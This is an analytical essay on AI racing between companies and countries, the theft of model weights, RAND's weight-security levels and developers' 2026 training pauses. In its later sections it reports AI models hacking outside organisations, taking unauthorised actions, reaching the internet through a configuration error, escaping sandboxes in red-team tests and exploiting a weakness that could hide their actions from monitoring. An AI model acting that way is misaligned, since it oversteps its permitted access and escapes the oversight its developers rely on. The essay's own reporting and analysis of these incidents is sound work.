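Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion describes a scenario in which the theft happens before anyone takes security seriously. Despite the risk of theft, a company builds a model that speeds up AI research about tenfold, mainly to make money. China steals it immediately. The US government then secures the company, so later models are safe from theft, but China's research is now much faster as well. To stay ahead, the US government races to build AI systems much smarter than people.

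Improving security after a theft can't restore the lost slack. Suppose Alder is four months ahead of Birch and builds a model that makes its research ten times faster. If Alder kept the model to itself for those four months, it could do research that would have taken 40 months at the old speed. If Birch steals the model after a week, Alder gets only about ten weeks' worth of research done before Birch has it too. Alder may pull ahead again if it has more chips, but it has lost the rest of the time when only its own research would have been faster.

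The commenter thinks preparing extreme security in advance would give the United States a larger lead, a better negotiating position and probably a longer delay before wildly superhuman AI. This assumes the US government is rational and cares at least somewhat about the right things. If it used the lead only to get further ahead, preventing the theft of weights would do little for safety.

Being unprepared could also have a benefit, because the company might have to pause while it installed the security it needed. The commenter doubts that the company would stop, especially if AI is advancing quickly. The pause might also come too early, before the company has the powerful AI systems that would make a pause most useful. Aschenbrenner describes the same choice for an unprepared United States, which could either press on and let China take the model or wait for security and risk losing the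 lead.

Security also slows research. Aschenbrenner uses a 10 per cent slowdown as an example. At 90 per cent of full speed, X's eight months would become 8.9, so X would give up less than a month to protect 18 months of slack. This is a very good trade for a country, but a company only three weeks ahead of a domestic competitor could lose first place, so it might refuse unless its competitors had to accept the same delay.

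### Does easy theft make racing pointless?

In a reply to tlevin, LessWrong developer habryka argues that better security could encourage racing. A country has less reason to race towards powerful AI if its rival can copy the result almost immediately. If it can keep the result to itself, winning is worth more, and losing is worse for the rival.

Suppose having a powerful AI alone is worth 100 to a country, having it when a rival does too is worth 40, and not having it is worth 0. If theft is impossible, coming first is worth 100 more than coming second. If immediate theft is certain, both countries get 40 and coming first gains nothing. If the chance of theft is 50 per cent, the winner expects 70 and the loser 20, so coming first is worth 50 more. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reaches a similar result for equal companies that publish their capability findings at once.

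The argument works better for a finished technology than for a model that does research. After stealing such a model, a country still has to race to build the next one, and it can now go faster. The side with more compute also keeps an advantage even when both have the same model. And if even a few months of sole possession could be decisive, as Aschenbrenner thinks, the prospect of a later theft does little to reduce the value of getting there first.

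Experience so far also suggests that the ease of stealing weights does little to deter companies from racing. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, keeping weights from foreign states would require a level of security never seen before, yet American companies have been racing anyway. They earn money from their models whether or not a foreign government has a copy, so better security probably wouldn't make them race much harder. Governments care more about keeping an advantage over other countries, so habryka's argument would apply more strongly if governments took control of the race.

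### Would access to each other's models calm both sides?

habryka also thinks that secrecy can make a race worse. Suppose two countries are level but each sees a 30 per cent chance that the other is far ahead. If being far behind would be terrible, both will invest more to be safe. Each then sees the other investing and invests more again. habryka compares this to the nuclear arms race, where being able to count the other side's weapons could stop the escalation, and guesses that it would be best if the major powers could access each other's models.

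tlevin replies that AI differs from nuclear weapons in important ways. Counting a rival's warheads doesn't give a country any warheads, but stealing a rival's model gives it the model. Warheads also do little to speed up the production of more warheads, while AI can do much of the work of building better AI. A country with thousands of warheads gains almost nothing from more, but one that has a powerful research model and decides not to use it might fall far behind.

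Companies could also be alarmed to learn how close their rivals are to superintelligence. tlevin expects them to underestimate this, since they underestimate how close they are themselves. habryka agrees that countries were probably underestimating it at the time, but thinks they could overreact later, as he believes they did with COVID. He also accepts that letting more countries use the best model for AI research is dangerous, even if it doesn't make them race harder.

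Theft is a poor way to reassure both sides, because only the thief learns about the other's model. In tlevin's example, Y learns how good X's model is, while X knows only that Y now has a copy. That doesn't ease X's fear, which is what makes X less willing to spend time on safety.

Letting a rival use the model online without giving it the weights would be safer. habryka thinks this could provide much of the same reassurance, but only if the rival could tell that it was using the best model and that the model hadn't been deliberately weakened. He suspects that this is hard to check without leaking information. Another commenter expects that a good enough way to check could be found with considerable effort, or that spies might provide the information anyway.

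Even if two rivals could see each other's best models, they might keep racing, because each would still need some reason to believe that the other would stop. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, quotes a result from *Racing to Ruin* that when trust is low, firms always keep racing until a disaster happens.

Another reason some people might prefer several countries to have powerful AI is the danger that a small group could use it to seize power. tlevin accepts that more AI projects could be better if this is the main danger and misaligned AI is unlikely. A leader with excellent security and no public oversight would be well placed to seize power, so tlevin wants transparency as well.

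### What if compute matters more than weights?

habryka thinks compute will probably matter more than weights or algorithms. A thief with few chips can run only a few copies of a stolen model and train its successor only slowly. tlevin agrees that theft matters less if getting from an automated researcher to a catastrophic AI takes a huge amount of compute.

The table shows how much slack X would have after a theft, for different compute advantages. It keeps X's eight months fixed and covers two ways that research speed might depend on compute. Without a theft, X would have another 18 months in every row.

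| X's compute compared with Y's | Slack if speed is proportional to compute | Slack if speed varies with the square root of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 120 months | 24 months |
| 10 times | 72 months | 17 months |
| 5 times | 32 months | 10 months |
| 1.25 times | 2 months | 1 month |

tlevin's fivefold ratio is close to the estimate for the United States and China as a whole. The ratio between their top developers is nearer 16, and Astral Codex Ten assumes a tenfold American advantage. With any of these ratios, X has at least ten months of slack after a theft.

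The last row shows how a country could have much more compute than its rival and still have little slack. Suppose the United States has five times China's compute, but its leading company controls only a quarter of the American total. If China put all its chips into one project, the American company would have only 1.25 times that project's compute. After a theft, it would have one or two months of slack unless the American government also pooled chips, as it does in *AI 2027*.

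Aschenbrenner also doubts that the United States will keep its advantage, because he thinks China could build power stations and data centres faster. The estimates for 2026 still show a large American advantage, so his prediction hasn't come true yet. If it does, theft will become much more dangerous for the leader.

A strong research model could make AI cheaper to train and run, as another commenter points out. This wouldn't necessarily help Y overtake X, because X could use the same improvements, but it would make stolen models more useful to small groups. habryka thinks, but is unsure, that a small group would currently need hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of compute to do anything dangerous with a stolen model, which would be hard to hide. Others reply that getting instructions for a biological weapon would take very little compute. If they are right, a theft could be a disaster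 even if it had no effect on the race.

### What if the thief doesn't have the algorithms?

Banerjee points out that a model's weights reveal its architecture, which is roughly how its parts fit together, but not much about how the developer trained it. A thief could use the model but might struggle to build a better one. The model might reveal some of the developer's methods if it had been trained on internal documents, though a reader of Banerjee's post doubts that this would work with current models.

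Aschenbrenner thinks that algorithmic secrets could be worth as much to China as a tenfold or larger increase in computing power. He assumes that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three a year. On that trend, a country with methods 18 months out of date would need about 5.6 times as much compute for the same result (10^0.75 ≈ 5.6). If Y also had only a fifth of X's chips, it would have about 1/28 of X's effective compute, and it would need far longer than 40 months at that rate.

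Y wouldn't stay that far behind, because a stolen model that can do AI research could also help it rediscover the missing methods. Banerjee adds that a thief good enough to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the secrets too. Y's lack of the remaining methods therefore gives X some extra time at the start, but how much depends on how quickly the stolen model can help Y rediscover them.

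The secrets are also worth stealing without the weights, because someone can explain an important idea in a conversation and a rival with its own chips can then use it. If X protects its weights but not its methods, Y might need much less than 18 months to catch up. G would then be smaller, and good weight security would save less of X's slack.

### Do open models make theft less valuable?

Banerjee points out that stealing the best model gains a thief less if anyone can download an open-weight model that is only a couple of months behind the frontier. According to Transformer, DeepSeek estimated that its open-weight V4 model was three to six months behind the frontier, though other estimates for V4 Pro reach eight months.

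These gaps are much shorter than the 18 months in tlevin's example. If Y needed only six months to match X's model, a theft would reduce X's slack by six months, leaving it with the same 32 months in the central case. In tlevin's pessimistic case, suppose Y could match X's model in four months and reach superintelligence five months later. Y would then take nine months in total, so X would have one month of slack even with perfect security. X could divert only about 11 per cent of its compute to safety, compared with 53 per cent in the original example.

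This seriously weakens the claim that security alone would give today's leaders a comfortable margin. But the gap between public models may understate what a thief could gain, because companies keep some of their best models to themselves, and the gap may be longer in the future.

A few months could also matter much more if the leader's internal model can do research and the best open model can't. With Banerjee's fivefold speed-up, a thief that got such a model four months before an open model caught up could use that time to do research that would otherwise have taken it 20 months. If the best open model could already do the same research, the thief would gain very little.

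## How well are model weights protected?

Leading developers can probably stop ordinary criminals from stealing their model weights, but not yet a powerful state that makes the theft a top priority. By the end of 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights. Developers could protect their weights better, but the work is slow and expensive, and a company in a close race has good reasons to put it off.

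### RAND's five security levels

After interviewing about 30 specialists in security and AI, the American research organisation RAND (2024) gave the field a common scale for the security of model weights. Each of its five levels is defined by the strongest attacker it would probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Standard commercial security products |
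| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Good industry practice, applied everywhere |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, corporate spies and disgruntled employees | Far fewer people with access, and two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Critical protections built into hardware, and four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network, and eight independent layers |

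RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. RAND defines SL5 as a system that could plausibly claim to stop *most* top-priority operations, so even SL5 would not guarantee protection. If a defence stops nine in ten serious attempts, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is still 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵).

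The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 would keep everybody out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

### Progress since 2024

Companies don't publish their security level. In the conference talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart (2025) informally estimated that most frontier developers had just about finished SL2 and were moving towards SL3. She thought the most advanced might be starting on SL4 and that some developers were much further behind. She is well placed to judge because she co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with the companies on reaching SL5, the top level.

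Her group released a draft standard for SL5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. They have in mind a company close to fully automating AI research, much like X in tlevin's example. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their design cuts the company's research network off from the internet and keeps the weights in a separate enclave inside that network, with a physical limit on how much data can leave.

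The aim is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The draft notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so a model worth stealing could exist before developers have that protection.

Some of the work is also hard to speed up. Current AI chips lack some of the security features in the draft, and chipmakers need years to add them. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. But ordinary government vetting would suit these companies poorly, because many of their technical staff aren't American citizens and Thiergart considers the clearance process too slow.

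### What developers have promised

Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, contributed to the SL5 draft, but their involvement does not commit any of the three companies to adopting it. Bengio and colleagues report that some developers commit to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, which is roughly SL3, while others have made no public security commitments.

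Anthropic's policy has changed several times. In the original 2023 version, the company committed to introducing stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage that required a standard called ASL-3 for models that can automate AI research. In the same passage, Anthropic wrote that it expected to need protection against states too, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration".

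Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covers criminals, corporate spies and state programmes that target many organisations, but not a state that targets the company specifically. Until May 2025, the only insiders it excluded were highly sophisticated ones working under a state's influence. Anthropic then narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. This leaves a large gap in the protection of the American lead, since a foreign government that wants the weights may well try to recruit an employee.

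Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, replaced much of this structure. It separates recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone, from a roadmap of the company's own goals, described as "not hard commitments". The July version keeps both parts. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company promises to try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it.

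Anthropic removes some details from the public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, though all its full-time employees can read the complete version. The omissions are sensible, but they mean outsiders cannot judge how far the company is from preventing a state from stealing its weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had criticised the earlier policy for giving only a vague estimate of the resources for containment, and recommended a measurable threshold.

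### Known thefts and leaks

The best-documented theft of AI secrets was by Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who took confidential documents to build a start-up in China. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, fined him $2,500 and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

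The thousands of pages Ding took from Google were about AI chips and supercomputing, not model weights. His case is still a warning about insiders, because Google has a reputation as one of the industry's leaders in security.

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. However, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in early 2024.

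Companies have also lost control of material less valuable than weights. In March 2026 researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files at public web addresses, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. The files came from a system for managing web content, so the lapse is weak evidence about how well Anthropic guards its weights.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. National security experts told RAND that the public never learns of the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states. Suppose there was a 20 per cent chance that a state had stolen frontier weights, and a 20 per cent chance that the public would know if it had. Hearing of no theft should then lower the estimate only from 20 to about 17 per cent. (Both starting figures are invented.)

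### What security costs

Security burdens a developer more through delay than expense. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, explains in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that if fewer employees can reach the weights, fewer can help to improve the model. Splitting up information inside the company also means that fewer people look at each research problem. Researchers who find the rules unbearable can join a nearby competitor. Brundage thinks a company couldn't accept measures that slowed it by, say, 50 per cent. Companies therefore tighten security gradually and do as much as they think they can without slowing down too much.

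A company can also easily ignore the benefits, because it may not lose any customers if a foreign state secretly steals its weights.

As in the example of X and Y, a short delay for security can be well worth it for the country but still lose a company first place if a domestic competitor is close behind. A close race between American companies can therefore weaken protection of the American lead over China.

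Accepting the delay might not protect the country's lead. If the competitor has weaker security, a thief can steal its model instead, which may be only a few weeks behind the leader's. Protecting the national lead therefore requires good security at every company near the front.

This is a strong argument for common rules or public money. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with more than 20 people from industry, government and research. It recommends public investment in security that companies can't justify commercially, and sharing classified threat intelligence with developers. Its highest-ranked priority is a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Three of the 12 authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI developers and could profit from the advice, but independent reviewers with no such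 interest checked the recommendations. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* goes further and proposes a national effort to reach the top security level.

### Could developers keep out a determined state?

Brundage thinks companies could protect the weights of at least the most important models. Weights are very large files, and almost nobody needs to handle them directly. Customers and most researchers only need to send a model questions and receive answers, so a company can keep the weights in a guarded data centre and control what leaves it.

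A model with a trillion parameters takes up a few terabytes. If a company let only one gigabyte a day leave the servers that store a two-terabyte model, copying the model over that connection would take about five and a half years. A limit that strict would suit a model for internal research better than one that serves millions of customers. The research model matters more for the lead, so a company might forgo the revenue from selling it in order to protect it.

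Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought they would be ineffective and badly disrupt legitimate work.

Brundage expects shared research to bring the costs down. He wants governments and philanthropists to fund it so that each company has less to invent for itself, especially free, well-documented software that lets staff use a model without being able to copy it, and chips that protect weights while a model is running. He also points to earlier successes. Governments have kept nuclear weapons out of terrorists' hands while keeping them ready for use, and companies protect the cryptographic keys behind online commerce even though billions of people depend on them.

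Others think that protecting AI from states is impossible, or would slow research too much to be worthwhile. They have plenty of evidence, including RAND's list of serious breaches at American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. AI is also harder to protect than Brundage's examples. A cryptographic key is tiny and does one simple job, whereas a research model has to read code, run experiments and exchange results with other systems constantly. No organisation has yet protected anything as valuable as such a model while using it as widely.

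A company can protect its lead without keeping its weights safe forever. If it replaces its best research model every four months, defences that delay a thief by six months leave the thief with an outdated model. Imperfect security could therefore preserve much of the leader's slack. The company would also have to find intruders quickly, because one who stays inside can take each new model as it appears, and RAND notes that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them.

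### Why research methods are harder to guard

Model weights are protected partly by their large file size, but the ideas behind a model can be conveyed in very little information. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the RAND scale to these ideas, which include ways of designing, training and running models. They are found in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Specialists at a workshop for the paper thought that even the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

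A stolen idea can also stay useful for longer than a stolen model, because a rival with the chips and engineers to use it can apply it to several generations of its own models. Research cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that better methods halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, which is close to the rate Aschenbrenner assumed. On that trend, if leaks cut a rival's lag in methods from nine months to three, the rival would need about 1.3 times the leader's compute to match its results, instead of 2.2 times.

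The main defence is to divide up knowledge so that few people understand the whole. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company could do this well enough to resist organised criminals without completely changing how it works. Stopping states might require isolated offices, government-style vetting, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. These rules would affect nearly everyone's daily work, whereas strict protection for weights can focus on a few machines. The rules could also slow the research that produced the US lead.

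Brundage would protect some methods for a while, but he expects protecting most of them to be too costly, especially as researchers often move between companies. He would put the largest shared effort into protecting the weights, even though a rival that learned the methods could still catch up sooner.

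## Do developers behave more carefully when they are further ahead?

Little evidence from 2026 suggests that a lead by itself makes developers careful. American companies paused training or withheld a model at least six times that year, usually because one of their own models had done something alarming, and none of these companies was far ahead of the others. However, Anthropic has made its strictest safety promise formally conditional on having a lead over its competitors.

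### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's main safety promise used to apply whatever its rivals did, and whether it was ahead of them or behind. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The promise was never fully binding, because Anthropic could always revise the policy.

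Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect with a new appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives two of the company's reasons. If Anthropic stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, less responsible companies could take the lead. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because admitting it could force a pause.

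The appendix in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, covers three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
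| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, with delays as needed |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

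The table has no row for a close race against careless rivals, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for changing the policy. In that situation, the company promises only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. If it goes ahead largely because rivals' models pose similar risks anyway, its published risk report must compare its models and safeguards with those rivals'. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report.

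A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. In July Anthropic clarified that steady progress doesn't count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. So if Anthropic were well ahead with a model that was dangerous in another way, such as helping people make weapons, the first row still wouldn't require a delay.

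Suppose Alder adopts these rules and reaches the threshold on 1 March 2031, four months before Birch. Alder has to decide whether four months is "soon". If it is, the first promise doesn't apply. If it isn't, Alder must delay, but only while its lead is significant. If Alder thinks a lead of less than a month is insignificant, it can carry on from 1 June, even if it won't have a strong safety argument until August. The promise commits Alder to using its lead for safety, but not to reaching any particular level of safety before it continues.

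Anthropic leaves "soon" and "significant" undefined and judges both for itself. The promise also binds it only if there is clear evidence that no rival is close, so any doubt counts in favour of continuing. Such evidence is hard to get because rivals have unreleased models. The incentive problem that GovAI describes also still applies to a leading company, since it may have to stop if it admits its model is highly capable.

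OpenAI's rule depends on what a rival releases, not on who is ahead. It belongs to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for its most serious risks. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would have to:

- confirm that the risks had really changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
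- judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. In 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of how it manages its most serious risks.

The clause makes some sense for misuse. Once anybody can download an unguarded model that is good at hacking, OpenAI prevents less harm by guarding the same ability in its own model. The clause makes much less sense for a model that might escape its developer's control, because a rival's careless release doesn't make OpenAI's model safer. A large lead would make the clause less likely to apply, since a rival far behind takes longer to build anything dangerous enough to trigger it. A lead could protect safety standards in this way, but that depends on how far behind the nearest careless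 developer is, wherever it is based and even if it publishes its weights.

### How long one company stays in front

Anthropic's first promise will matter only if one company can get well ahead of all the others, and that has become rare. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, in The Decoder, reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

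These figures count every change in the leading model, including some where a company replaced its own model. The table lists each new leader from August 2025 to June 2026, using Epoch's scores.

| Release | New leader | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.5 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.4 |
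| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.7 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.9 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.3 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 161.0 |

OpenAI led from December to June with four different models. It is doubtful that Anthropic's Fable 5 then overtook it. ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had taken first place by one point, giving Anthropic its first lead since 2024, but the scores in the table put the model 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, and the two models' error ranges overlap almost completely.

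OpenAI's lead during those months was still short. Anthropic took 12 weeks to release a model that matched GPT-5.4 Pro and less than seven weeks to roughly match GPT-5.5 Pro. That spring, the best Chinese model in Epoch's data, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, scored about the same as Gemini 3 Pro had six months earlier. The United States was therefore about six months ahead of China, while its leading company was two or three months ahead of the next one. OpenAI's lead may have been even smaller, because Anthropic's staff already had Mythos Preview for much of that time.

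In June 2026 Anthropic cited this kind of rivalry as a reason not to pause alone. According to Quartz (2026), the company stopped short of calling for one developer to pause immediately, because that would change who leads without producing the wider deliberation it wanted. It thought a credible slowdown would need several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on each other.

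Being in front might still help safety by giving a company more influence. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over, and says those companies often become much more interested in the same practices. He thinks this works best for the leading company, but admits that staying in front also speeds up the whole field. Zvi accepts that the effect is real but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think spreading them justifies a faster race.

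### Six decisions to hold back in 2026

| When | What the company held back | Reason it gave | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic: general release of Mythos Preview | The model's ability to find and combine software flaws | Nine weeks, until the release of Fable 5 |
| July and August | OpenAI: some frontier training | A model's break-in at another company | Two weeks for one kind of training, longer for its largest run |
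| August | Anthropic: some training of unreleased models | Unauthorised actions by Claude models | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model's access to the internet | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour by the model | The company shelved its planned October release |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | A "higher standard of safety" | At least six weeks |

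Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to partners in Project Glasswing, who used it to find and fix software flaws before the public had a comparable model. If Mythos Preview was about as good as Fable 5, it was roughly three points ahead of any public model when the partners received it on 7 April. OpenAI closed that gap 16 days later with GPT-5.5 Pro, but Anthropic kept the restriction for nearly seven more weeks. Anthropic's overall lead therefore can't fully explain its caution, though it may have stayed ahead in hacking ability, and it had restricted the model because of that ability.

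The delay seems to have had some benefit. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos, though some of these organisations might have found those flaws with other tools. The restriction didn't obviously slow Anthropic's work on its next model.

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Altman called the hack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause its own training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI says it stopped one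 kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

An earlier promise may have played a part. OpenAI had pledged in its safety policies to pause development at a "critical" threshold until it had better controls. Fortune (2026) reported that several outside experts thought the break-in might have crossed that threshold. At the end of July, OpenAI had not confirmed whether the break-in had done so.

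On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations. Staff had discovered the hacks by reviewing 141,000 test runs. About a month later, the company revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It continued to release models that autumn, including updates to Mythos and Fable.

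The two summer pauses probably overlapped. When the two leading companies slow down at the same time, neither falls behind the other, so neither needs much of a lead. Altman had spoken publicly about OpenAI's pause by the end of July, so Anthropic's managers could have known that their closest rival had slowed too. No public account establishes that this influenced them.

In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause was short but unusually thorough, because it also covered the company's own use of its frontier models, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

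OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and tightened its networks before it resumed. This is good evidence that a pause of less than two weeks can make a company safer, at least against escapes. But on 22 October METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, reported several weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

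On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Three days later it resumed training its frontier models.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* quotes Amodei as writing that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents" or to a credible concern about one. He said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic also pushed back full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones.

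Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These are the company's own figures, and the number of fixes doesn't indicate how serious the problems were.

The six-week delay put Anthropic at real risk of falling behind OpenAI or Google, but at much less risk of falling behind a Chinese company. Amodei puts the leading American companies a few months apart and China generally six to 12 months behind. If "a few" means three, six weeks is nearly half of a typical gap between American companies, but only 12 to 23 per cent of the gap with China. The median model has stayed at the top of Epoch's index for slightly longer than six weeks.

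### Was it the lead or the incident?

Most of these decisions look more like responses to incidents than results of a company's lead. Three of the six followed an incident, and in two others staff had learned something worrying about the model itself. If incidents explained the decisions, companies should stop soon after something goes wrong and resume once they have fixed it, and OpenAI's September pause did end after the company had made its repairs. If leads explained them, companies should hold back most when they are furthest ahead and resume when a rival catches up, but Anthropic kept Mythos Preview restricted after OpenAI had caught up on Epoch's index.

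Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence that a lead makes developers more careful. Anthropic was near the front, and by Amodei's account nothing had just gone wrong. According to Zvi's summary, Amodei also argued that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

But other things had changed too. Anthropic had had its own incidents that summer, and OpenAI's had alarmed the whole industry. Amodei was calling for laws that would slow every company down, and a voluntary delay made it easier to argue that he meant it. Anthropic had also raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, which made it easier to afford what Amodei called "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But the listing also brought pressure against delay from shareholders who want growth.

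An incident may give a developer a reason to stop, while a lead makes stopping easier. Separating the two effects would require comparing similar incidents at companies in different positions. The one such comparison available mildly favours the claim about leads. Google's Gemini model hacked into three companies during a test of its abilities in May 2026, when Google was behind both OpenAI and Anthropic on Epoch's index. Google disclosed the attacks only in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. At the start of that month, Nolan described Anthropic as only the second leading developer, after OpenAI, to reveal a training pause.

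The two leading companies paused publicly, but Google, which was behind them, didn't. Google may have paused without announcing it, or its incident may have been less serious. KTVU reports that Gemini guessed a password in one case and found passwords and credentials in a public repository in the others, whereas OpenAI's AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. Google's rivals also acted after the Hugging Face break-in had drawn widespread attention, while Google's own incident came before it.

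Pressure from staff may matter as much as either explanation. OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, and some had signed a petition for slower development, according to Axios. If a company depends on a few hundred people whom any competitor would hire, it has reason to listen to them whether or not it is ahead.

The most natural test of a long lead is the year when GPT-4 was the leading model, and the result is discouraging. In July 2023, four months into that year, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured so far to a new team working on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received anything close to that. OpenAI had a bigger lead than any company has had since, and it apparently didn't use it to keep its best-known safety promise. Its managers may not have known how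 long the lead would last, and the models of the time were far less dangerous, so a leader today might act differently.

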